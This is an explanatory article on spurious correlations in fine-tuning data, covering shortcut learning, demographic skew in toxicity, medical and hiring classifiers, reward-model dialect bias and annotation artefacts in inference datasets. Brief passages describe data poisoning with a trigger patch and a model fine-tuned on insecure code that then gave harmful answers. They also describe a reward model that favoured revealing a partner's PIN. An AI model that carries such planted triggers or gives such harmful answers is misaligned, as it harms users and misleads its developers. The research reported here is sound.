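# Spurious Correlations in Fine-Tuning Data and How Models Learn Them

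## What fine-tuning is and what makes a correlation spurious

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, which developers choose for a particular task or behaviour. Companies use it to turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant, and researchers use it to build classifiers, such as one that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative. Besides what the developers intend to teach, the dataset contains accidental patterns. For example, positive reviews may mention a restaurant's ambiance more often than negative ones do. Such a pattern is a spurious correlation if it predicts the label or behaviour in the training data but is not part of the intended task. A model that learns it can do well on tests where the pattern holds and then make mistakes where it doesn't.

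### The stages of training

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. During pretraining, the model repeats this prediction across a huge collection of text. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes training as adjusting the weights to reduce prediction error.

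The adjustment works by gradient descent. Developers first choose a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. For next-token prediction the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and moves every weight a small step the other way:

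θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the average loss on a batch of examples and η for the step size. The program repeats this update over many batches. Each step changes the weights in whatever way tends to lower the loss a little, and the formula has no term for why an answer is correct.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on different data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as training on pairs of prompts and responses, which teaches the model to follow instructions and format its answers well.

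Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better. In one version, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs of answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a reward model or a fixed rule, such as a check that a maths answer is right.

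Developers use "post-training" to mean everything after pretraining. It used to be a very small part of the work. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant built from GPT-3, Türkoğlu gives 4.9 units of computation for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Post-training's share has probably grown since. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training for the 32-billion-weight version of the openly documented model.

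### Cue, intended feature and shortcut

The intended feature is the property the developers want the model to respond to, which in the reviews is the writer's opinion of the restaurant. The cue is the feature that is spuriously correlated with the label, in this case a mention of ambiance. If the trained model relies on the cue instead of the intended feature, it has learned a shortcut. The spurious correlation is in the data, and a model trained on that data may or may not learn the shortcut.

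*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) created a spurious correlation in a public set of restaurant reviews by keeping only the positive reviews that mention ambiance and the negative ones that do not. In the resulting 4,038 training examples, the ambiance cue always agrees with the label. A model trained on them learned to predict positive sentiment when "ambiance" appeared. The paper held back 4,279 counter-examples to test for this shortcut.

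"Spurious" has a narrower meaning in statistics, where it describes a correlation that is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon's phase affects both, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but brightness still helps predict the tide. In a first sample of 65 machine-learning papers, Bell and Wang found very few that used a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to carry over to new data, differed from what a human would use, or caused social harm.

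If spurious correlations are defined by the intended task, whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the developers want. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) shows this with a standard test case, photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often against water in the world as well as in the dataset, but the correlation is spurious because the developers want the model to look at the bird. If they wanted to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the intended feature and the bird would be the spurious cue. Other correlations come only from how the data was collected, for example if every waterbird picture came from a photographer who signs the corner.

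### A worked example

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 reviews, 500 positive and 500 negative, and the cue agrees with the label in 900 of them. Those 900 are the majority examples. The 100 in which the cue points the wrong way are the minority examples, and their fraction of the whole is the minority share, λ = 100/1,000 = 0.1. If the disagreements fall evenly on the two labels, the reviews form four groups:

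| Group | Training examples | Accuracy of a cue-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, mentions ambiance | 450 | 100% |
| Negative, no mention | 450 | 100% |
| Positive, no mention | 50 | 0% |
| Negative, mentions ambiance | 50 | 0% |

A rule that uses only the cue is right as often as the cue agrees with the label. On new reviews from the same source, it scores 90%. On reviews where mentions of ambiance are unrelated to opinion, it scores 50%, no better than chance. If the agreement rate is reversed, so that the cue agrees with the label in one case out of ten, it scores 10%. The rule is the same in all three tests, and it gets every minority example wrong in each.

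Average accuracy hides this because it weights the groups by size:

average accuracy = (1 − λ) × majority accuracy + λ × minority accuracy

If 90% of examples belong to the majority group, a model that gets 98% of majority and 50% of minority examples right averages 93.2%. A model that gets 88% right in every group averages about five points less, but it is a much safer choice if the cue may stop working.

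Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It is 0% for the cue-only rule and 88% for the even model. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also defines the groups by combining label and cue. The measure is hard to use in practice when nobody suspects the cue, because someone must already suspect it to form the groups. Estimates are also rough for small groups. With 50 test examples and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about seven percentage points.

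### Several rules that fit the same data

Training won't necessarily arrive at the intended rule, even though that rule can fit all 1,000 examples and the cue-only rule fits only 900. A large network can also fit every example by following the cue and memorising the 100 exceptions, but its accuracy then falls to 90% on new reviews. Steinmann and colleagues note that networks with far more weights than the task needs are especially prone to this.

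When λ is zero, even new data from the same source cannot distinguish the rules. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a small network on a toy dataset to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all predicted the answer. The network easily classified new pictures of the same kind, but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the answer, because it had learned to rely on location.

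Language models do the same thing. In a 2026 experiment, reported in *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, developers fine-tuned a model to separate Spanish code from English prose. They meant it to recognise code, but the training examples could also be separated by language. When the model was given English code or Spanish prose, it classified them by language.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Such models may behave very differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from structural conflict, in which a model must use the spurious cue to get the best possible score on the training distribution. Their example is a set of skin photographs in which doctors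 had marked suspicious lesions with ink. The ink may reflect things the doctors knew that the photographs don't show, so a model that ignored it would lose accuracy. In underspecified cases, a model could ignore the cue without losing accuracy, and whether it does may depend on chance.

An earlier experiment shows how much chance matters in fine-tuning. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On test data similar to the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with chance at 50%, on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited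 the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Runs near zero, which could not be identified from their ordinary test scores, had in effect learned that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other one.

### Label noise, overfitting and data poisoning

Label noise means wrong labels. McCoy and colleagues found that all 100 of their models got the same 526 of 9,815 test examples wrong, and some of those examples were arguably mislabeled. Minority examples have correct labels, but they can be mistaken for label noise because a model that relies on a shortcut gets them wrong too. A developer who cleans the data by deleting examples the model gets wrong may therefore delete the only evidence against the cue. Label noise can also create a spurious correlation if raters systematically mislabel reviews because of the cue.

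Overfitting is easier to distinguish from shortcut learning. An overfitted model has learned details that work on the training examples but fail on new ones from the same source, so an ordinary held-out test exposes it. A model that relies on a shortcut passes that test, and in Geirhos and colleagues' classification, only data that differ systematically from the training set can distinguish the shortcut from the intended solution.

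Data poisoning produces the same kind of pattern on purpose. An attacker adds a few training images with a small coloured patch, all labelled "horse", and the trained model then classifies anything with the patch as a horse. The model learns the patch through gradient descent, as it would any other cue. However, the attacker picks a trigger that ordinary inputs lack, while an accidental cue turns up in everyday use. Researchers also plant cues, as with the filtered restaurant reviews, so that they can measure the shortcut against a known answer.

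### Why fine-tuning is exposed

Fine-tuning datasets are small compared with pretraining datasets. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 45 billion of post-training text, a ratio of about 130 to 1. Small samples are more likely to contain strong correlations that arise by chance. With 100 examples and balanced labels, a cue unrelated to the label will agree with it in 60 or more cases about 3% of the time, and text has thousands of features that could be such a cue. With 1,000 examples, 60% agreement by chance almost never happens.

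More data, however, only removes correlations that arise by chance. If a source is systematically skewed, a million examples from it will have the same minority share as a thousand. The way developers assemble the data is probably the bigger problem. The supervised set for Olmo 3 Instruct holds 2,152,112 prompts from 22 sources, including separate collections for algebra, Python, refusals and tool use. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert and colleagues (2024) describe how they built such a mix. They identified skills on which their baseline lagged, gathered or generated data for each one, tuned each skill's mixture while ignoring the other evaluations, and then merged the results. In the merged set, any quirk of one source becomes a cue for that source's behaviour, and there may be no minority examples at all.

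*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports, for example, that answers to maths prompts in the Tülu 3 data often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The finished model also used the phrase, including on some coding prompts.

The data also leave the limits of a behaviour unclear. Refusal examples show the model that it should refuse certain requests, but the data rarely include enough harmless requests with similar wording to establish where refusing should stop. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with classical shortcut learning, in which the correct answer is usually well defined for every input. The developers of an assistant may not have decided how it should respond to some inputs.

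In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) attribute spurious correlations to the choices of dataset curators, which shape both the task and the traits that accompany it. They model the gradient from each example as the sum of a task part and a part for the accompanying trait. If the trait part moves the weights in the same direction in every example, its effect adds up, while much of the variation in the task part averages out. This split is an assumption, but it fits a result they cite from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model on insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect did not appear when the same code had an educational framing.

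Spurious cues come from several sources. One is demographic skew, where a label is unevenly linked to a social group or to markers of it, such as names and dialect. The people or models who write examples leave annotation artefacts, such as a favourite word that goes with one label. Human raters and AI judges add their own preferences. Ettinger and colleagues observe that the preferred answer in a pair is often significantly longer, and that models then learn length along with quality. Scraping and collection leave watermarks, file formats and website markup in the data. When each behaviour has its own dataset, that dataset's layout or phrasing can come to trigger the behaviour, which Murray and colleagues call chunky post-training.

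## Demographic skew

Demographic skew is an uneven link between a label and a social group, but people use the name for three different problems. A dataset may contain few examples from a group, the group's examples may have different labels from everyone else's, or the annotators may differ from the people whose words they judge. Each problem causes a different error, as the table shows for a hypothetical filter that flags toxic comments.

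| What is uneven | Example | Typical error | Does a held-out test from the same source reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 100 of 10,000 comments use a certain dialect | More mistakes on that dialect, in both directions | Yes, if the test set has enough comments in the dialect |
| Labels | 60% of comments naming a religion are toxic, against 10% of the rest | Harmless comments that name the religion get high toxicity scores | Yes, if someone compares false-positive rates |
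| Annotators | Outsiders mark a dialect's friendly slang as offensive | The filter repeats the annotators' mistake | No, because the test labels contain the same mistake |

Only the uneven labels are themselves a spurious correlation. If 1% of comments use a dialect, they contribute roughly 1% of the average loss, so training does little to correct mistakes on them. But the dialect doesn't necessarily predict either label. Unrepresentative annotators create a spurious correlation when they misread one group's writing in a consistent direction.

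These problems are hard to tell apart from a model's errors alone. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists the make-up of the online user pool, the biases of the labellers and the method of choosing items to label as possible causes of the same fault in toxicity classifiers. The remedy depends on the cause. Adding examples helps when a group has too few, but if the annotators are biased, having them label more examples adds more of the same mistakes.

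### Identity terms in toxicity data

In the best-known early case, which concerns the word "gay", a classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied this classifier in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. It was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

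The word appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the held-out data 9.6% of comments were toxic, and if the training data had about the same share, Bayes' rule gives

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A comment with the word was about six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment. "Homosexual" had a similar skew (0.8% against 0.2%), while "atheist" and "feminist" had almost none.

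To measure the shortcut, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates, half of them toxic, and inserted identity terms to make 77,000 test sentences. They then tried to remove the shortcut by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most skewed terms. Because toxic comments tend to be short, the researchers balanced each term separately within each length range. They also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages instead, to test whether any extra data would help.

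Their measure adds up, over all terms t, the distance between the false-positive rate for that term and the overall rate:

Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

The total gap fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the chosen passages and rose slightly, to 77.72, with the random ones. These totals exceed the number of terms, so they presumably also add up the ten training runs of each model. If so, balancing cut the average gap per term from about 15 percentage points to a little over 10, which still left a good part of the problem in place. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

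The classifier was a convolutional network, an older design than today's language models. Pretraining did not eliminate the problem. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes earlier work in which a toxicity classifier built on BERT gave too much weight to identity terms and too little to the words around them.

Who is harmed depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes every comment above a threshold, people who write about being gay lose their comments. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, comments containing the word "gay" may appear sooner, while other comments take longer.

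### African American English in hate-speech data

Dialect can act as a cue even when the text mentions no demographic group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used sets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They used an automatic detector to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect used by many but not all African Americans. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller set (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

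Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each set and compared its mistakes on the two dialects:

| Training set and error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller set: other tweets labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger set: other tweets labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger set: spam, abusive or hateful tweets labelled "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

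The last row shows the opposite error. The classifier missed far more objectionable tweets when they were in White-aligned English, so the targets of that abuse are also worse off.

Overall accuracy would not have shown this. On the smaller set, the classifier correctly labeled 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of those in White-aligned English. Annotators had marked 77% of the whole set as offensive, and an even higher share of the tweets in African American English, so guessing "offensive" for those tweets was usually correct.

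The pattern also appeared in tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race, where tweets by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely to receive the "offensive" label. Sap and colleagues state that this comparison assumes the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) independently trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

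The correlation alone does not show that the annotators were at fault. The collectors of the smaller set had used a list of hate-speech terms to find tweets, and the search may have picked up harmless slang from one dialect along with real abuse from others. To test whether the annotators contributed, Sap and colleagues gathered five new judgments on each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race.

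Without the extra information, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. The figure fell to 33.1% when workers saw the dialect label and 30.1% when they got the instruction about race. The tweets' wording was the same in every condition, so a sizeable share of the "offensive" labels reflected what workers didn't know about the speaker.

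The experiment is good evidence that context changes labels, but weaker evidence about how the makeup of the worker pool affects them. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as White, and the experiment did not test whether a different pool would have answered differently. Some workers may also have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Records of who labelled the data would help answer these questions, but many datasets include little of this information.

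### Occupations in biographies

Annotators or search terms may have created the correlation in the toxicity data, but the imbalance in occupations also exists in the world. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They trained three types of classifier, ranging from one based on simple word counts to a neural network, to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which stated the occupation.

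They compared true-positive rates, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier assigns to it. The word-count model correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. In general, the smaller a gender's share of an occupation, the lower its true-positive rate.

Suppose a recruiter contacts only the surgeons whom the model finds. If π is women's share of surgeons, their share of those contacted is

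π × TPR_women / (π × TPR_women + (1 − π) × TPR_men)

Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, but the formula gives 11.6% as their share of the surgeons correctly identified. Whenever the smaller group also has the lower true-positive rate, its share of the people correctly identified is below its share of the people who qualify. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the people correctly identified in each round formed the pool for the next, and the minority's share kept shrinking.

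Removing first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies narrowed the gaps and barely reduced accuracy. But for the word-count model, the correlation between women's share of an occupation and their advantage in recognition fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. A neural network could still predict gender from the remaining text. It was correct 68.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, where chance would give 50%. The most informative words included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the occupation classifier put more weight on them after the pronouns were removed.

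### Chest X-rays and the patient's group

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray far better than radiologists, who cannot do it reliably. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether disease classifiers use such information as a shortcut. They started from networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained 3,456 versions on chest X-rays from a Boston collection, using several training methods across four diagnostic tasks.

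For each version, they froze the internal features and trained a second, simple classifier to predict age, race or sex from them. They also measured how much more often the disease model missed illness in one group than in another. These gaps reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The gaps tended to be larger in versions whose features predicted the group more accurately. The correlation between prediction accuracy and gap size was 0.82 for age when the task was declaring an X-ray clear, and 0.59 for sex when the task was detecting a collapsed lung.

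Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode a patient's age without using it to make the diagnosis. The correlations across versions make it likely that many models do use it, but they are not a direct test, because versions that encode age more strongly may also differ in other ways.

The known fixes worked well on new images from Boston. Methods that give more weight to badly served groups, or that remove group information from the features, closed a gap of about 20 points between age groups in detecting an enlarged heart, and the models ranked patients about as accurately as before. Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other sources, including hospitals in Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not reliably carry over. In five of the sixteen combinations of task and patient group,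 models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relation was only weakly positive.

One model trained on Stanford's data shows how a gap between men and women can appear when only the data changes. On Stanford's own data, it wrongly labeled sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, that rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women.

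Models chosen because their features encoded the least information about a patient's group had smaller gaps between groups at a new hospital than models chosen for having the smallest gaps at the original one. This is the most useful practical finding. It held on average across 42 settings, so it is a sensible default for choosing a model, but a hospital still has to measure the gap on its own patients.

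In these cases, the model misses an illness and the patient is treated late. Larger and more general models have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model pretrained on images and text, using five public sets of chest X-rays. The model underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients, especially Black women. Its gaps between groups were larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

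### When a condition really is more common in one group

A critic could reply that a model which uses age or sex has simply learned something true. Suppose a disease affects 20% of group A and 5% of group B, and an X-ray shows a faint sign that is four times as common in the sick as in the healthy. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by four:

Group A: (0.20 / 0.80) × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%

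Group B: (0.05 / 0.95) × 4 ≈ 0.21, a probability of 17%

The two patients have the same sign but different chances of being ill. A model that ignores the group must give both the same probability. If the groups are equally large, its best estimate is 36%, which is too low for one patient and too high for the other. Ignoring a real base rate therefore makes predictions less accurate, and some of the people harmed are sick patients in group A.

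Using the base rate also has a drawback. If the hospital recalls everyone above 30%, it will recall the patient from A and send the patient from B home. Sick people in B who show only this faint sign will all go undiagnosed, even though the probabilities are correct. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot have both accurate probabilities within each group and equal error rates between groups. Yang and colleagues observed this conflict in their models for declaring an X-ray clear. The models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

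Using group membership as evidence is most defensible when it adds diagnostic information that the rest of the input lacks. Sex is a direct causal factor in breast cancer, and Yang and colleagues argue that in such cases a model should rely on it as much as its real effect warrants. The case for using race is usually weaker, because race may affect disease only indirectly, for example through income, and that link can vary between places and over time.

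A base rate learned in one hospital may also be wrong in the next. Collapsed lung appears in 3.4% of the Boston images, 0.3% of those from Alicante and 28.4% of another American set. These figures cover all patients, not separate groups, but they show how much a base rate depends on which patients a dataset includes and why the images were collected. Biased labels are another problem. If doctors have long missed a disease in group B, part of the difference between 20% and 5% comes from their errors, and a model that uses the difference will repeat them.

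A fairly simple way to check whether the group is hiding the intended feature is to test the model on clear cases, where the evidence should outweigh the base rate. If the X-ray shows a sign 1,000 times as common in the sick as in the healthy, the probabilities in the example become 99.6% and 98.1%, so the group hardly matters. A model that still misses many clear cases in group B is using the group in place of the image. In a related test, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from their biographies, swapped the pronouns and titles, and left everything else unchanged. The predicted occupation changed in 4.6% to 12.2% of cases, depending on the classifier.

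Sometimes a model's score should leave out even a correct base rate. A radiologist who asks what an image shows already knows the patient's age. If the score already reflects age and the radiologist, unaware of this, adjusts for it again, age is counted twice. It is safer to have the model assess only the image and to add the base rate explicitly afterwards.

The case against using base rates is even stronger in hiring. The recruiter wants to know whether this person is a surgeon, and the small number of women in the profession is no reason to doubt a woman's record. If that number is low because of past discrimination, a model that uses it adds to the harm, and its choices then lower the base rate for the next round. The same objection applies to a filter that treats "gay" as toxic. The word predicted toxicity in the training data, but "I am a gay man" is not a toxic sentence.

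### Whether balancing the groups removes the shortcut

If uneven labels cause the shortcut, a natural fix seems to be adding or discarding examples until each label is equally common in every group. The group would then no longer predict the label, and a model that used only the group would do no better than chance.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this with a network pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned on two collections, one labeled with objects, such as plates and skis, and the other with activities, such as cooking. They trained a separate program, the attacker, to guess from a picture's correct labels alone whether it showed a man or a woman, and another to guess from the model's outputs. The model has amplified the link with gender if its outputs predict gender better than equally accurate labels whose errors are random.

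| | Guess from correct labels | Guess from model outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, original data | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| Objects, balanced data | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| Activities, original data | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| Activities, balanced data | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

After balancing, the labels predicted gender only slightly better than chance, but the models' outputs still revealed a good deal about gender, and amplification did not fall.

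Wang and colleagues attribute this to features that nobody had labelled, such as children in the background of cooking scenes. An invented example shows how that can happen. Take 400 pictures, 100 for each combination of man or woman and cooking or not cooking. The data are perfectly balanced. Now suppose children appear in some of them:

| | Cooking | Not cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
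| Men | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Of the 140 pictures with children, 100 show cooking, so a child is a useful cue. A model that predicts cooking whenever it detects a child will predict it for 90 of the 200 women and 50 of the 200 men, although equal numbers of women and men are cooking. To prevent this, the developer would have to balance children as well, and then aprons, kitchens and anything else that correlates with both gender and the label.

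The experiment has weaknesses. The balanced object set was about a quarter of the original size, and the model trained on it was noticeably less accurate. The attacker that used the model's outputs received detailed scores, while the one that used the labels received only yes or no, which probably exaggerates the amplification. For objects, the outputs revealed less about gender after balancing, 63.2% instead of 70.5%. These results suggest that balancing removes the direct link between group and label and can weaken the shortcut, but does not remove group information that reaches the model through other features. The results for scrubbed biographies support this interpretation, as do those for identity terms whose false-positive rates still differed after added Wikipedia passages had balanced the data.

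Balancing also does not correct wrong labels. If annotators misread half of the tweets they labeled "offensive" in one dialect, including equal numbers of "offensive" tweets from another dialect does not help. When base rates really differ between groups, a balanced medical dataset teaches the model false base rates, and someone must correct its probabilities before doctors can use them.

### Reward models and chat assistants

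Researchers have since asked the same questions that early studies asked about narrow classifiers of reward models, whose scores developers use to train chat assistants. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used rule-based programs to rewrite the texts in African American English, then checked whether each model still scored the preferred answer higher.

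All 17 models became less accurate, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher in the rewritten version. An assistant trained on such scores could be less useful and less safe for people who write in the dialect.

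The reward models also scored replies in mainstream English higher, even when the prompt was in African American English. This would tend to steer an assistant away from the user's dialect, which is less clearly a fault than the loss of accuracy. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English trusted a chatbot less when it used their dialect, but they also cite people's frustration at having to change how they write to get a good answer.

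Results on text by human writers were much less consistent. On 2,365 pairs of real posts or speech and their mainstream translations, some reward models scored the mainstream version higher, but more scored the original higher. These texts had no prompts and came mostly from social media, unlike the data that reward models normally score. For the rewritten texts, readers found the output of one of the rewriting programs only moderately natural. The evidence for a loss of accuracy is therefore decent but comes from artificial text, and the evidence for lower scores for the dialect in general is mixed.

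Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the preference datasets and suggest that the models saw too little of it in training. Annotators who dislike the dialect could produce a similar result, but the developers of most reward datasets publish little about who their annotators were.

Recent comparisons suggest that ordinary fine-tuning mostly preserves the demographic biases a language model learned in pretraining. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, partly reduced gender bias, but that the biases of the base and tuned models had a correlation above 0.98, so the pattern stayed nearly the same even as its size changed. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that tuning raised the expertise scores that models produced for most groups but left the order of the groups largely unchanged.

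Later stages of training may matter even less. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tracked a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, on a test that compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, where 0.5 means no overall preference. The score was 0.591 after SFT, 0.599 after preference fine-tuning with DPO, and 0.594 after 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The score for socioeconomic status began and ended at 0.71. These figures start after SFT, so they don't show the effect of SFT itself.

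Fine-tuning aimed at a particular bias can do more. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), a version of Mistral attributed different emotions to men and women in otherwise similar descriptions. Changing the prompt did not help, but after fine-tuning, the researchers detected no difference for any emotion. Such gains can depend on how the model is used. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced dialect bias overall when a model judged one text at a time, but widened the gaps for several traits, including intelligence and laziness, when the model compared two texts directly.

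Language models now also stand in for human annotators, and this can skew labels much as the make-up of a human annotator pool can. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of the same models as substitutes for female annotators on a toxicity task. The post-trained versions gave much more consistent ratings, but these were further off on average. Collecting more ratings can reduce random disagreement but does not remove an error that every rating shares, and the consistency makes that error easy to mistake for agreement.

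## Writing habits of annotators

Annotation artefacts arise when the people who write training examples have habits that go with one label, such as a favourite word or a typical sentence length. One early case was a story-completion test in which the writing style of the two possible endings helped show which was right. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Language models now generate much of the data used for fine-tuning, and their text has recurring patterns too.

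### How workers wrote the sentence pairs

Each inference example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and a label. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be true or false. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 550,000 such pairs. Its makers showed online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label. MultiNLI, a later dataset of over 400,000 pairs, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

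Suppose a worker has to contradict a caption about a boy in a large pool. The worker could invent a subtle contradiction, but "Nobody is in a pool" takes a few seconds to write and is clearly false. The same formula works for the next caption with a person in it. Writing that the person is sleeping is also easy, and it contradicts almost any activity. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, point out that nothing in the procedure encouraged workers to write less obvious sentences.

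To write an entailment, workers often made the caption vaguer, so that a dog in a field became an animal outdoors. To write a neutral sentence, they added something the caption didn't mention, such as a purpose.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports how often certain phrases appear with particular labels in SNLI. "Nobody is" appears 1,784 times and "nobody has" 340 times, always with the contradiction label. "Is sleeping" appears 3,737 times, 86% of them with that label. The three labels are about equally common, so a phrase unrelated to the label would appear with each one about a third of the time.

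The minority share for "nobody is" is therefore zero. "Nobody is in the street" follows from "The street is empty", but SNLI's training data has no entailment examples containing the phrase, so a model can treat "nobody is" as proof of a contradiction without making any errors on the training data.

### Tests that hid the premise

If the label depends on how two sentences relate, a classifier that sees only the second, the hypothesis, should do little better than always guessing the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis. It scored 67% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI it scored 52% to 54%, where the same guess would have scored 35%.

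Single words can predict the label of only some hypotheses, because even the most predictive words are fairly rare. Sentence length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. This is partly because annotators often add a purpose when writing neutral hypotheses and remove details when writing entailed ones.

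Poliak and colleagues independently ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. The gain was largest on SNLI, at about 35 percentage points, and was about 20 points on MultiNLI. Workers had written the hypotheses in both. In five other datasets, workers had only judged existing pairs, and on three of these the network did no better than guessing the most common label.

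A high score does not prove that annotators caused the pattern. The network scored 86.6% on a dataset that programs had built by converting older annotations, where always guessing the most common label would score 65.4%. Many of the hypotheses stated that a participant in an event was sentient, and the network could use knowledge about the world to guess correctly that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. On another converted dataset, the cue was probably bad grammar, because automatic word substitutions had garbled many of the hypotheses that did not follow from their premises.

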